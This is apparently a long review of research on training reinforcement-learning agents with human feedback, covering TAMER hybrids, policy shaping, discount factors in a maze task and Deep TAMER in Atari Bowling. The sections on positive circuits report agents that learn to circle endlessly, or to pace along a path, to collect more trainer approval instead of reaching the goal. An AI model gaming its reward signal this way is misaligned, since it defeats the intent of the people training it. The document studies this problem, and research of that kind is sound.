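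### A second task: balancing a pole

Knox and Stone added Cart Pole in their 2012 paper. In this task, a simulated cart moves left and right to keep an attached pole upright. The agent earns +1 for each step the pole stays within a set angle of vertical, so a higher score is better here. One of them trained the reward model. Each hybrid then learned for 150 episodes.

Action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa alone and the TAMER agent, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. Q augmentation also beat them, but by significantly less. Reward shaping, even at its best setting, made no significant difference to Sarsa's performance.

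Knox and Stone also varied β over a wide range, since choosing the best value after the fact had made the 2010 hybrids look easier to use than they were. Action biasing and control sharing did best on three tests: their score at the worst value of β, the range of values that helped, and whether the same values worked in both tasks. Across the four methods, directly influencing action choice helped and interfering with Sarsa's learning hurt. Q augmentation, which does both, ranked in between.

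*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011), an earlier workshop version, described the software as a reimplementation. The repeated Mountain Car results are therefore a partial check on the original code, but not on the trainers, because both papers reused the 2010 training records. Knox and Stone later again used recorded Mountain Car training to test other discount factors.

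### Training while the agent learns

A trainer who has to finish before Sarsa starts can't step in when the agent later goes wrong. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, let a trainer join at any time. A β that simply shrinks with each episode doesn't work here, because a trainer who arrives at episode 60 would have little influence. Their program instead keeps track of where the trainer has recently given feedback. It stores a trace e between 0 and 1 for each feature, raises the traces of active features during training and lets them decay afterwards. The weight in a given situation is

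β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the features f)

where c is a constant and the features f lie between 0 and 1. With c = 100, β might be 90 in a part of the task that the trainer has just covered and 5 in a part the trainer has barely seen.

Two of the researchers acted as trainers. They started training the agent after it had learned from environment reward for 0, 20 or 60 episodes, and stopped 10 episodes later, for 120 sessions in all. Action biasing beat Sarsa at every starting time. But the 60-episode group's advantage over optimistic Sarsa was no longer clear once Knox and colleagues accounted for that group's somewhat easier starting positions.

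Reward shaping improved performance during training too, but then collapsed. Within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving, scores plummeted, and they took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues traced the difference to the discount factor. Leaving β out for simplicity, reward shaping makes the agent learn a sum of two returns:

Q(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) + Q_Ĥ(s,a)

The first adds up future environment reward and the second adds up future approval, with the same discount factor for both, which was 1 in this task. If the discount factor for approval is 0, Q_Ĥ(s,a) is just Ĥ(s,a) and the formula becomes action biasing. Action biasing therefore treats approval as TAMER does, as a judgment that already accounts for future consequences, but still adds up environment reward over the whole episode. Knox and colleagues took the collapse as support for TAMER's myopia, though they thought a small discount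 factor above 0 might still help.

A TAMER agent following some of the trained models would drive back and forth forever from certain starting positions and never reach the hilltop. Action-biasing hybrids that used these faulty models averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, depending on when training started, compared with −98 to −104 for hybrids with sound models. Environment reward therefore made up for the fault almost completely. The fault may not have been a ceiling, since a trainer who saw the car looping could have corrected it, but the sessions lasted only ten episodes.

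Knox and Stone extended simultaneous training to Cart Pole in 2012. Action biasing and control sharing both earned more reward than Sarsa in Mountain Car and Cart Pole, and even the weakest Cart Pole result was almost twice Sarsa's reward. But the trainer was again one of the researchers, and each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

The same runs suggest that the two signals add to each other. Unsurprisingly, training from the first episode gave the highest total reward. Knox and Stone then compared equal stretches of learning from the start of training. Agents that had already learned from environment reward for 20 or 25 episodes did better in three of the four comparisons and equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer episodes of training.

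### When the trainers are volunteers

The hybrid results in Cart Pole described so far all came from a researcher who knew the system. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the same four methods on Cart Pole and a small version of Pac-Man with ten volunteers, who each did five runs. In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing did better than the other two methods, as Knox and Stone would have predicted. In Cart Pole, all four did only slightly better than ordinary Q-learning.

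Yu and colleagues blamed the difficulty of judging a continuously moving cart, which leads to more mistakes. The amount of feedback may also have mattered, because they asked for it on only about 1 per cent of steps to limit the volunteers' workload.

In their simulations, a program played the trainer in Cart Pole. When it gave feedback on every step but was right only half the time, which amounts to random advice between two actions, all four methods did badly and control sharing never settled on a policy. Frequent errors hurt action biasing and control sharing much more than the two methods that change rewards or values, because feedback influences the agent's actions more directly. That same influence makes them effective with a good trainer. With a trainer who was right 80 per cent of the time, feedback on 1 per cent of steps was enough for all four methods to learn faster than Q-learning.

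### Policy shaping: estimating how often the trainer is wrong

A hybrid could avoid much of this damage if it knew how reliable its trainer was. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), built that into the method. They treat each key press as evidence about which action is right, instead of as a quantity to add to rewards or action values. They assume that the trainer knows the right action but that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct only with probability C, which they call the consistency of the feedback. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state, Bayes' rule gives

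P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one approval makes the probability 0.8, and three net approvals make it 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985. With a less reliable trainer at C = 0.55, three net approvals give only 0.65, and it takes 21 to reach 0.985. At C = 0.5, the feedback has no effect.

The agent also learns from environment reward, using a version of Q-learning that tracks the uncertainty of each action value, so it can calculate the probability that each action is best. The program multiplies these probabilities by those from the trainer's feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent calculates from experience that the trainer's favourite has a 20 per cent chance of being better. Three net approvals at C = 0.8 multiply the odds by 4³ = 64 and raise that chance to 94 per cent. If the chance from experience were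 0.1 per cent, the same approvals would raise it only to 6 per cent. The balance between trainer and experience thus shifts with the evidence, and the designer doesn't need to choose a schedule for β.

Griffith and colleagues compared this with three of Knox and Stone's methods, using a simulated trainer in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a road-crossing game. The scores below are each hybrid's gain in total reward over 300 episodes relative to learning from environment reward alone, as a fraction of the maximum possible. The perfect trainer comments on every action and is always right, while the fallible trainer comments on half and is right 80 per cent of the time.

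| Method | Pac-Man, perfect | Frogger, perfect | Pac-Man, fallible | Frogger, fallible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Policy shaping was clearly best with the perfect trainer, but action biasing beat it in Pac-Man with the fallible trainer. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, policy shaping still helped, while the other three methods made almost no difference.

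These comparisons somewhat favour policy shaping. Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C but kept the other methods at settings tuned for the perfect trainer and the smaller game. They argue that C is easier to set because it depends only on the trainer, not on the size of the task. When the agent used an estimate of 0.55 instead of the true 0.8, most of the benefit disappeared. An estimate of 1.0 made learning faster in these games, though they warned that overestimating C could lead to a worse policy in general.

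Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who judged recorded games. With C set to 0.7, a Q-learning agent used their judgments while playing 1,000 games. Its average scores on two boards were 462 and 413, compared with 426 and 354 without feedback. Feedback from a simulated trainer that knew one way to win every game led to scores of 444 and 372, because the trainer marked moves as wrong if they belonged to a different winning strategy, while people accepted several ways of winning. Cederborg and colleagues recorded how well each person played, to balance their groups, but did not compare those scores with the agents'. All the agents eventually learned to play these boards optimally, so the feedback improved cumulative performance but not final performance.

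*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) fills a gap in the method by describing an agent that estimates each trainer's C as it learns. In its simulations, a trainer who was always wrong was as useful as one who was always right, because the agent learned to do the opposite. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) still uses policy shaping to guide exploration with advice from people who are unsure of it.

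The assumption that a trainer's errors are independent is the weak point for studying performance ceilings. C describes a trainer who knows the right action but sometimes presses the wrong key, whereas a trainer with too little foresight makes the same mistake every time. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once is probably more likely to misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, ten disapprovals of a good action put the odds against it at about a million to one, even if all ten come from a single misunderstanding. The agent then needs equally strong evidence from environment reward to overrule them. Action biasing with a shrinking β is cruder, but it phases out the trainer's influence on a schedule, even if the trainer keeps repeating the mistake.

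### Do weak baselines flatter the hybrids?

Knox and Stone acknowledged that better algorithms than Sarsa(λ) existed for Mountain Car. They chose Sarsa(λ) because it was popular and representative, and because they wanted to know whether human reward could improve a given learner. *Model-Based Exploration in Continuous State Spaces* (Jong and Stone, 2007), from their own laboratory, had described alternative agents that first learn to predict the effects of their actions. These agents learned benchmark problems faster than contemporary agents that only estimated action values.

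Several details of the experiments also favoured the hybrids. In 2010, Knox and Stone tuned Sarsa for total reward over 500 episodes but also compared final performance. In Cart Pole, they gave up some of Sarsa's performance to make it more stable and to stop it from balancing the pole so long that the runs never finished. In the experiments where a person trained the model first, Knox and Stone did not count the training episodes, although 20 or so episodes make little difference to a run of 500.

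None of this undermines the narrower conclusion that a trainer's model can improve Sarsa. The hybrids used the same Sarsa settings as the baseline, so they shared most of its handicaps, and the best methods succeeded in two tasks. The evidence is much weaker for the suggestion that environment reward alone might never reach the hybrids' level. Two versions of Sarsa without human help ended four steps per episode apart only because their starting values and settings differed. Mountain Car has only two state variables and three actions, and environment reward defines the best policy completely. A learner that explored thoroughly enough should be able to find that policy, so Sarsa's plateau doesn't show a limit on what an agent can learn from environment reward.

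A stronger baseline would shrink TAMER's early lead, and might have erased it in Mountain Car, where the lead lasted only five episodes against a well-tuned Sarsa. It would also leave TAMER further behind at the end, because the TAMER agent's performance stays where its trainer left it. Hybrids would have less to add in such an easy task. Knox and Stone expected hybrids to help most where an agent must explore for a long time before any informative reward arrives. The games on which researchers later tested hybrids with deep networks are closer to that condition.

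## A grid world: can human reward teach the goal as well as the moves?

The best hybrids in Mountain Car added up environment reward over a whole episode but used human reward one action at a time. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone instead raised γ above 0 for human reward, in agents that received no environment reward. They tested whether the agent could learn the trainer's goal as well as which moves the trainer liked.

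### What approval can convey

With γ = 0, a reward model can encode only a policy, so the trainer's feedback has to indicate the right move in every situation. Much simpler feedback can be enough when γ is near 1.

Suppose a trainer knows a 25-step route to a goal, and a 19-step route also exists. The trainer gives a reward of 1 only when the agent reaches the goal. A myopic agent learns only the last step from this reward. With γ = 0.99, a route of n steps is worth 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.79 for the trainer's route and 0.83 for the shorter one. An agent that can work out where its moves lead will therefore take the shorter route, though its trainer never thought of it. If something later blocks that route, the agent can look for another, because the goal is still worth 1.

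A high γ allows this but doesn't guarantee it. In a task that never ends, a trainer might give +1 for every move they would have made themselves and −1 for every other move. The agent then earns the most reward by copying the trainer, and it learns nothing about the purpose of the moves. Knox and Stone thought it plausible that people train this way, and participants' descriptions of their own strategies supported that view.

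Most designers had chosen low discount factors for human reward without commenting on the choice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone compared six projects other than TAMER, writing to the researchers for some of the settings. Five used values from 0.7 to 0.9, and the exception was the system with 5-millisecond steps. Values below 0.9 are rare with programmed reward.

### VI-TAMER: planning with predicted approval

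To compare discount factors fairly, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER. It learns the reward model Ĥ exactly as TAMER does, then applies value iteration, a standard planning method. Value iteration needs a map of the task, T(s,a,s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The program repeatedly goes through all the states and updates each one:

V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)]

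The sum is over the possible next states s′. V(s) is an estimate of the most approval the agent can collect from s onwards, with later approval discounted. Like Q-learning, the update passes value back from later states to earlier ones, but it does this by calculation, so the agent doesn't have to walk the path each time. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the square brackets. When γ = 0, the second term is zero and VI-TAMER becomes TAMER.

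A simulated robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 cells. It could move up, down, left or right, and the shortest route took 19 moves. Each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, during which the program updated every cell about 40 times, so the plan reflected new feedback within a few steps. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute differences in performance to the choice of γ, whereas in Tetris a weak learner might have caused them.

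The trainers were online workers with a reward key and a punishment key. Before training, each steered the robot to the water three times and did a practice session. Knox and Stone asked them to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible and promised 25 per cent more pay to the half whose robots did best.

### Why praise can keep an agent from the goal

An episodic task ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the agent can then receive no more reward. This causes trouble for a far-sighted agent if its trainer gives more positive than negative reward, as most trainers do. Knox and Stone checked the records of 27 people who had trained Tetris agents and 19 who had trained Mountain Car agents. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear 10 lines a game gave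 more praise than punishment. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive feedback even in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst.

A generous trainer can easily create a positive circuit, a loop of moves that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in approval. If a loop earns 0.5 per step on average, going round it forever is worth

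0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

which is about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Suppose an agent on this loop could also step straight into the goal for a reward of 10. It finishes at γ = 0.9 but keeps circling at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the loop's value has no limit, so no final reward is large enough. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

Trainers could prevent this by punishing each wrong turn enough to cancel the praise on the rest of the loop, but people seldom teach that way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 online participants to teach virtual dogs to follow a path into a house and stay out of a garden. Each participant judged 24 separate moves on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats). The responses for a six-move loop that followed part of the path and returned through the garden added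 up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Seventeen participants tended to reward the dog for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. A dog that maximised reward could exploit this by pacing back and forth along the path.

Of these people, 92 per cent said a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises rather than get no response at all, so most did not assume that dogs ignore the future. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave less praise for correct moves as the dog improved, but on the last day 24 of them still gave a net reward for the loop. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments in which people interactively taught learning programs, including some that maximised reward.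 It concluded that people are strongly biased towards using praise to signal that an action is correct, not as a reward for the learner to accumulate. An agent that adds up praise is therefore not using it as most trainers intend.

### More approval, worse performance

Knox and Stone first looked for positive circuits in the recordings from their 2009 Mountain Car study. They fitted a fixed reward model to each of the 19 trainers' feedback and trained a version of Sarsa(λ) on its predictions for 4,000 episodes, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the hilltop.

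At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Performance at γ = 1 was good at first, then collapsed after a varying length of time. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles. The Tetris agents' scores levelled off, but these agents' scores fell as they learned to earn more approval.

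The trainers in those recordings had been teaching myopic agents, and they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. The maze experiment therefore assigned each of 42 trainers at random to a live agent with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The success rate fell as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, it was significantly lower at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not at γ = 0.7.

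At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did reach it. Trainers seemed to adapt to the discount factor, since every trainer with a myopic agent gave mostly positive reward, while most of those whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

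This adaptation was usually not enough. The maze was small enough for Knox and Stone to check every trainer's final reward model for positive circuits, and they found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3 per cent, although the article's preview of results gives 86.6 per cent). Even among trainers who gave mostly negative reward, half had created a positive circuit.

A designer could remove the problem by making all feedback negative, so that the agent always gains by finishing sooner. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. In a task that can also end in failure, the agent might choose the quickest ending, even if that means failing.

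### Sending the agent back to the start

To fix this, they made the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, the program moved it to the start and treated this as an ordinary step, so the agent could keep earning approval after reaching the goal.

To see why this helps, suppose a generous trainer adds a constant c to every reward. In a continuing task, every policy gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, a route that ends after n steps gains only c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). This gain grows with n, so the added reward favours routes that take longer or never end.

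Suppose the loop earns 0.5 per step and the trainer's praise averages 0.8 per step along the correct route. At γ = 0.99 in a continuing task, looping is worth 50 and repeatedly visiting the goal is worth about 80, so the agent goes to the goal. The remedy still depends on the trainer, because the agent would choose a loop that earned 0.9 per step, however often the goal sent it back to the start.

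Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change and analysed results from 107 trainers. Success rates were now similar at every γ below 1. The highest was at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Generous trainers no longer had worse agents. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) described the γ = 0.99 result as the first known success in training a far-sighted agent with human reward, excluding the system with very short steps.

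But far-sightedness had no clear advantage on the original maze, since a myopic agent could learn the route too. Knox and Stone therefore gave the successfully trained agents two tests without a trainer.

### Unfamiliar starting points and a blocked path

In the off-path test, each agent started from ten cells that were not on the shortest route and had 100 steps to reach the water. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents succeeded from all ten cells. Agents with lower discount factors succeeded less often. Knox and Stone cautioned that agents with different discount factors might have explored these cells by different amounts during training.

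In the obstacle test, Knox and Stone blocked a cell on the shortest route, two cells below the goal, and again allowed 100 steps. They set the predicted reward for moving into the blocked cell to 0 because the trainer had never judged such a move.

| Discount factor | Successfully trained agents | Agents that got round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

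No agent with γ below 0.9 got past the obstacle. One would expect this of a myopic agent. If it turns back, it reaches cells where its reward model still predicts the most reward for the old route, so it returns to the obstacle.

The off-path test is weaker evidence than the obstacle test that the agents had learned the goal. The cells along the usual route carried plenty of approval, so an agent that planned its way back to that route would reach the water even if it placed no special value on getting there. The obstacle test required more, because the agent had to leave the usual route and find another way to the water. But reaching the water also returned the agent to the start, where it could collect approval along the first part of the route again. An agent could therefore pass even this test by planning to repeat the route, without having learned that the trainer wanted it to find water.

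Knox and Stone concluded that agents with higher discount factors learn about the task's goals, and that such an agent might, in the right circumstances, learn a policy "far superior to that envisioned by the trainer". In one passage of the 2013 paper, they wrote that information about goals leads agents to policies that surpass those known to the trainer. In the later, longer article, they wrote only that it has the potential to do so.

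The caution was justified. The nine agents that got round the obstacle did something their trainers had never shown or rewarded, so they went beyond the feedback they had received, but nothing suggests that they went beyond what their trainers could foresee. The trainers could see the whole maze and had already steered the robot through it three times, so most of them could probably have found the detour easily. Testing whether agents can exceed their trainers' foresight would take a maze too large or confusing for the trainer to plan a good route, but with a goal that is easy to recognise.

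The program also gave the agents a complete map, which would be missing in most real tasks, so they never had to discover where a move would lead. The trainer supplied a set of values, and the planner worked out the consequences. This is why a far-sighted agent might outdo its trainer, but its foresight can be no better than its map and its planner.

### When the agent plans only nearby

A computer can update all 30 cells of the maze many times between steps. In a large task it can't update every state that often, and most learning algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this local updating with a variant called aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulated 40-step paths from the robot's current cell and updated only the states along them. They kept the continuing task and the γ of 0.99.

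The robot now took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 when the program updated every cell. Far fewer agents reached it ten times within the 450-step limit (p = 0.0001). In this setting, the continuing version of the task had no clear overall advantage over the episodic version.

Knox and Stone again traced the problem to the trainer's generosity. All values started at 0 and most feedback was positive, so the cells that the planner updated soon had higher values than distant cells it had never updated, and the robot stayed near them. The trainer then had no chance to praise moves near the water, and without that praise the planner was unlikely to send the robot there. Maps of the learned values fit this account, since many distant cells were still at 0. The variant also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubted that this mattered much,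 because with four possible moves at each step, four times as many updates would extend an exhaustive search by less than one step.

Starting with high values for unexplored cells would make the agent explore more, but it would also make the agent ignore its trainer for long periods while it tried things the trainer had discouraged. Much of the speed that makes human reward attractive would be lost. Knox and Stone thought a milder version, such as starting at an estimate of the average reward, might work, but left it for later research.

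Mountain Car gave a similar result. With the same 19 recorded trainers, making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards. The car did best on average at γ = 0.7, reaching the hilltop 8.4 steps sooner than at γ = 0, though this difference could be due to chance. Performance fell steadily at higher values and was especially poor above 0.9. A moderate discount factor may therefore have helped, but the high ones that could teach a goal did not work.

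Knox and Stone also added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. Falling in sent the robot back to the start in the continuing version and ended the episode in the episodic version. Planning over the whole maze in the continuing version again did best. In the episodic version, however, the agent that planned only over nearby states outperformed the one that planned over the whole maze, which suggests that a better optimiser can do more harm when human reward favours the wrong behaviour. Knox and Stone suspected that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits.

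For practical systems, they recommended staying with myopic learning, because local planning is hard to avoid in large tasks. They expected the greatest future gains to come from far-sighted agents, probably in continuing tasks.

### What became of far-sighted learning

Some later work kept VI-TAMER's basic design. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) both describe a more general form of TAMER in which the agent learns a value function from predicted human reward and tries to maximize the total. The 2019 paper adds demonstrations by the trainer. There still seems to be no clear evidence that such an agent, trained on live approval alone, can plan ahead better than its trainer in a large task.

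MacGlashan and colleagues objected that planning with human reward requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of an episode. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), needs neither. It treats each feedback signal as an advantage and adjusts the policy directly, making approved actions more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They used it to train five behaviours on a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH improves the long-term return until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. As with TAMER, however, the result depends on how well the trainer anticipates the later consequences of each action.

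Optimising human judgments over the long term worked better when people compared video clips instead of rewarding single actions. Systems that use live feedback have also returned to using environment reward. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes GUIDE as combining continuous human ratings with a sparse reward at the end of the task. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses human interventions to guide a robot arm that also learns from sparse task rewards, and still reports that learning becomes harder as tasks get longer. In both systems, the agent can learn about distant consequences from the task reward, so the results don't show how far ahead human reward alone can teach an agent to look.

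## Atari Bowling: agents that outscored their trainers

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) compared agents' scores with their own trainers' scores in the Atari 2600 game Bowling. After 15 minutes of training, six of the nine agents outscored the people who had trained them. None of the TAMER experiments in Tetris, Mountain Car or the maze made this comparison.

The game follows the rules of ten-pin bowling. The player moves a figure up or down to choose where to release the ball, bowls, and can then make the ball curve once while it rolls. The agent chose about 20 times a second whether to move up, move down, bowl or do nothing.

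### Learning from the screen

Earlier TAMER agents received a short list of useful numbers, such as column heights in Tetris. A Deep TAMER agent receives the two latest screens as greyscale images of 160 by 160 pixels, a total of 51,200 numbers. A weighted sum of these pixels, with separate weights for each of the four actions, would have 204,800 weights. A trainer gives only about 1,000 feedback signals in 15 minutes, which is far too few to set that many weights.

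Warnell and colleagues therefore compressed the screens before any person was involved. They trained an autoencoder on screens from random play. Its encoder network turns each state into 100 numbers, and its decoder network is trained to rebuild the pixels from them. They then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder. During training, the feedback adjusts only a small network that takes the 100 numbers and predicts human reward for each action. This network has roughly 2,000 weights, about a hundredth of what the weighted sum would need.

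The rule for learning from a key press also changed. For each recent step, the program calculates

loss = w × [Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

where h is the trainer's feedback and w is the probability that it referred to that step. The original TAMER combined its predictions for all the recent steps and compared the combination with h. Suppose a press of +1 applies equally to two steps, for which the model predicts 0 and 2. TAMER averages these to 1, finds no error and changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the press separately, so it raises the first and lowers the second.

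Finally, Deep TAMER reuses the trainer's button presses, whereas TAMER learned from each one only once. It stores every press in a replay buffer, together with the steps the press might refer to. The program updates the network whenever a new press arrives, typically every 25 steps, and also every 10 steps with a random sample from the buffer, so most updates use stored feedback. The agent is still myopic, meaning it chooses each action only for the immediate feedback it predicts.

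### Nine trainers, 15 minutes each

Each of the nine trainers first played two full games, which introduced them to Bowling and let Warnell and colleagues measure their skill. They then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes. After that, the experimenter reset the agent and the trainer taught it from scratch for 15 minutes.

On average, the agents passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes. After 15 minutes, they passed the score of a professional games tester, which Atari researchers commonly use as a benchmark. The three agents that did not beat their own trainers roughly matched them.

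Double DQN and A3C, two deep networks trained on environment reward, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, as expected of agents that usually need tens of millions of frames. Even after days of training, published agents of this kind scored only 35 to 70 points. Deep TAMER also outscored the previous best Bowling agent, a deep Q-learning agent that had started from human demonstrations.

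The original TAMER also failed when nine people used it to train agents on the same screens. This comparison doesn't show which of the new parts mattered, because TAMER's linear model worked from raw pixels, while Deep TAMER had a pretrained encoder, a neural network, a different loss and a replay buffer. Warnell and colleagues varied only the assumed delay of the trainer's response.

### Trainers who waited for the pins to fall

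In the main experiment, Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds from the agent's action to the trainer's feedback was equally likely. At 20 steps a second, this spread each press evenly over about 76 steps. They also tried the gamma distribution from the earlier TAMER work with eight trainers, and the agents learned less well.

They attributed the difference to trainers waiting to see how many pins fell. Feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin it was for. The gamma distribution assigns less than 1 per cent of the credit to actions more than 2 seconds old, while the even distribution assigns them about 53 per cent.

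The trainers therefore didn't have to predict where a ball would go. They could watch it arrive and then press a key, and the long credit window applied their feedback to the earlier steps, including the throw. This is imprecise, since most of the 76 steps had little to do with the result, but over many throws the steps that mattered coincided with approval more consistently than the others.

It also helps that one throw has little effect on the next, so an agent that looks only at immediate approval loses almost nothing. A strike's score includes the pins knocked down by the next two balls, but knocking down as many pins as possible is still a good plan on every throw. In Tetris, by contrast, a credit window of a few seconds could not link a poor placement to the end of the game.

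Bowling is hard to play well because small differences in the release point or the moment of the spin change the result. Judging a throw is easier, since anyone can see that ten fallen pins are better than six. Warnell and colleagues used this contrast between playing and judging to explain why feedback had beaten demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that agents can play better than their trainers, but it hardly tests whether they can plan further ahead.

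### How human is the human benchmark?

Warnell and colleagues called their method a promising way to create agents with superhuman performance. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* singled out the comparison with the trainers as notable. The comparison is valuable, but it relies on a weak measure of human skill.

Two games are a small sample. If a player's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of two games has a standard error of about 18. The two games were also the trainers' introduction to Bowling, and nobody tested them again after they had spent 25 minutes watching agents play, when some of them would probably have scored higher.

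The count of six agents out of nine beating their trainers is not conclusive either. If agents and trainers were equally good and ties were impossible, there would be about a one in four chance of at least six agents winning. If the other three results count as ties, however, the agents won all six decided contests, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening by luck. The agents' lead in average score, which opened halfway through training, is somewhat better evidence that they played better than these nine people had.

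The professional tester's scores are also a low standard. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) called them a beginner's baseline and argued that claims of superhuman play based on them are misleading. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the tester is 100 per cent, they found that the median world record across 58 Atari games was about 4,400 per cent.

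The gap is much smaller in Bowling because the score has a maximum. Random play earns 23 points and the usual human baseline is 161. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists the human record as 300, which is about 200 per cent on a scale where random play is 0 and the baseline is 100. A later research group reported an average of around 180 for Deep TAMER, or about 114 per cent. Its agents outscored the tester who set the baseline but remained far below the best human players.

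Sources disagree even on the game's maximum score. Warnell and colleagues give it as 270 because they say the game allows no extra balls after the tenth frame, and ten strikes without extra balls add up to 270. According to Atari Archive, a history of the console's games, Bowling awards the extra balls and a perfect game scores 300. The human record supports 300.

### What environment reward achieved later

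Agents trained on environment reward have since overtaken Deep TAMER. MuZero, which plans with a model of the game that it learns, averaged 260 points in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). In *Agent57* (2020), Badia, Piot and colleagues reported 251 for an agent that also receives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and adjusts its discount factor during training. Agent57 was the first deep agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

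These agents needed enormous amounts of play. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, found that Agent57 was still scoring 34 points in Bowling after a billion frames, and developed a faster successor called MEME. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports a similar improvement with Dreamer, which learns from play simulated by its own model of the game.

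| Agent | Learns from | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | human reward | 15 minutes | about 180 |
| Agent57 | environment reward | 1 billion frames | 34 |
| Agent57 | environment reward | 90 billion frames | 240 |
| MuZero | environment reward | 200 million frames | 133 |
| MuZero | environment reward | original, longer run | 260 |
| Dreamer | environment reward | 200 million frames | 250 |
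| MEME | environment reward | 200 million frames | 262 |

At the console's 60 frames a second, 200 million frames are about 39 days of continuous play and 90 billion are more than 47 years, though computers run the games much faster. Agents trained on environment reward now reach much better final performance in Bowling, but a human trainer still gets an agent to a respectable level with several thousand times less play.

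MEME can bowl well without memorising one perfect sequence of key presses. By default, the Atari emulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, so an agent can repeat a lucky throw exactly. Kapturowski and colleagues also trained and tested MEME with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the agent's new choice. With this setting, MEME averaged 265 after 200 million frames.

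Agents still don't always score high in Bowling. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) focuses on agents that need much less computing power, and its comparison includes several that score only 30 to 47.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) explains part of the difficulty. When a player knocks down all the pins in one turn, the game adds the points only at the end of the next turn, together with that turn's points. An agent trained on the score therefore has to work out much later which actions earned the points, whereas a human trainer can approve a strike as soon as the pins fall.

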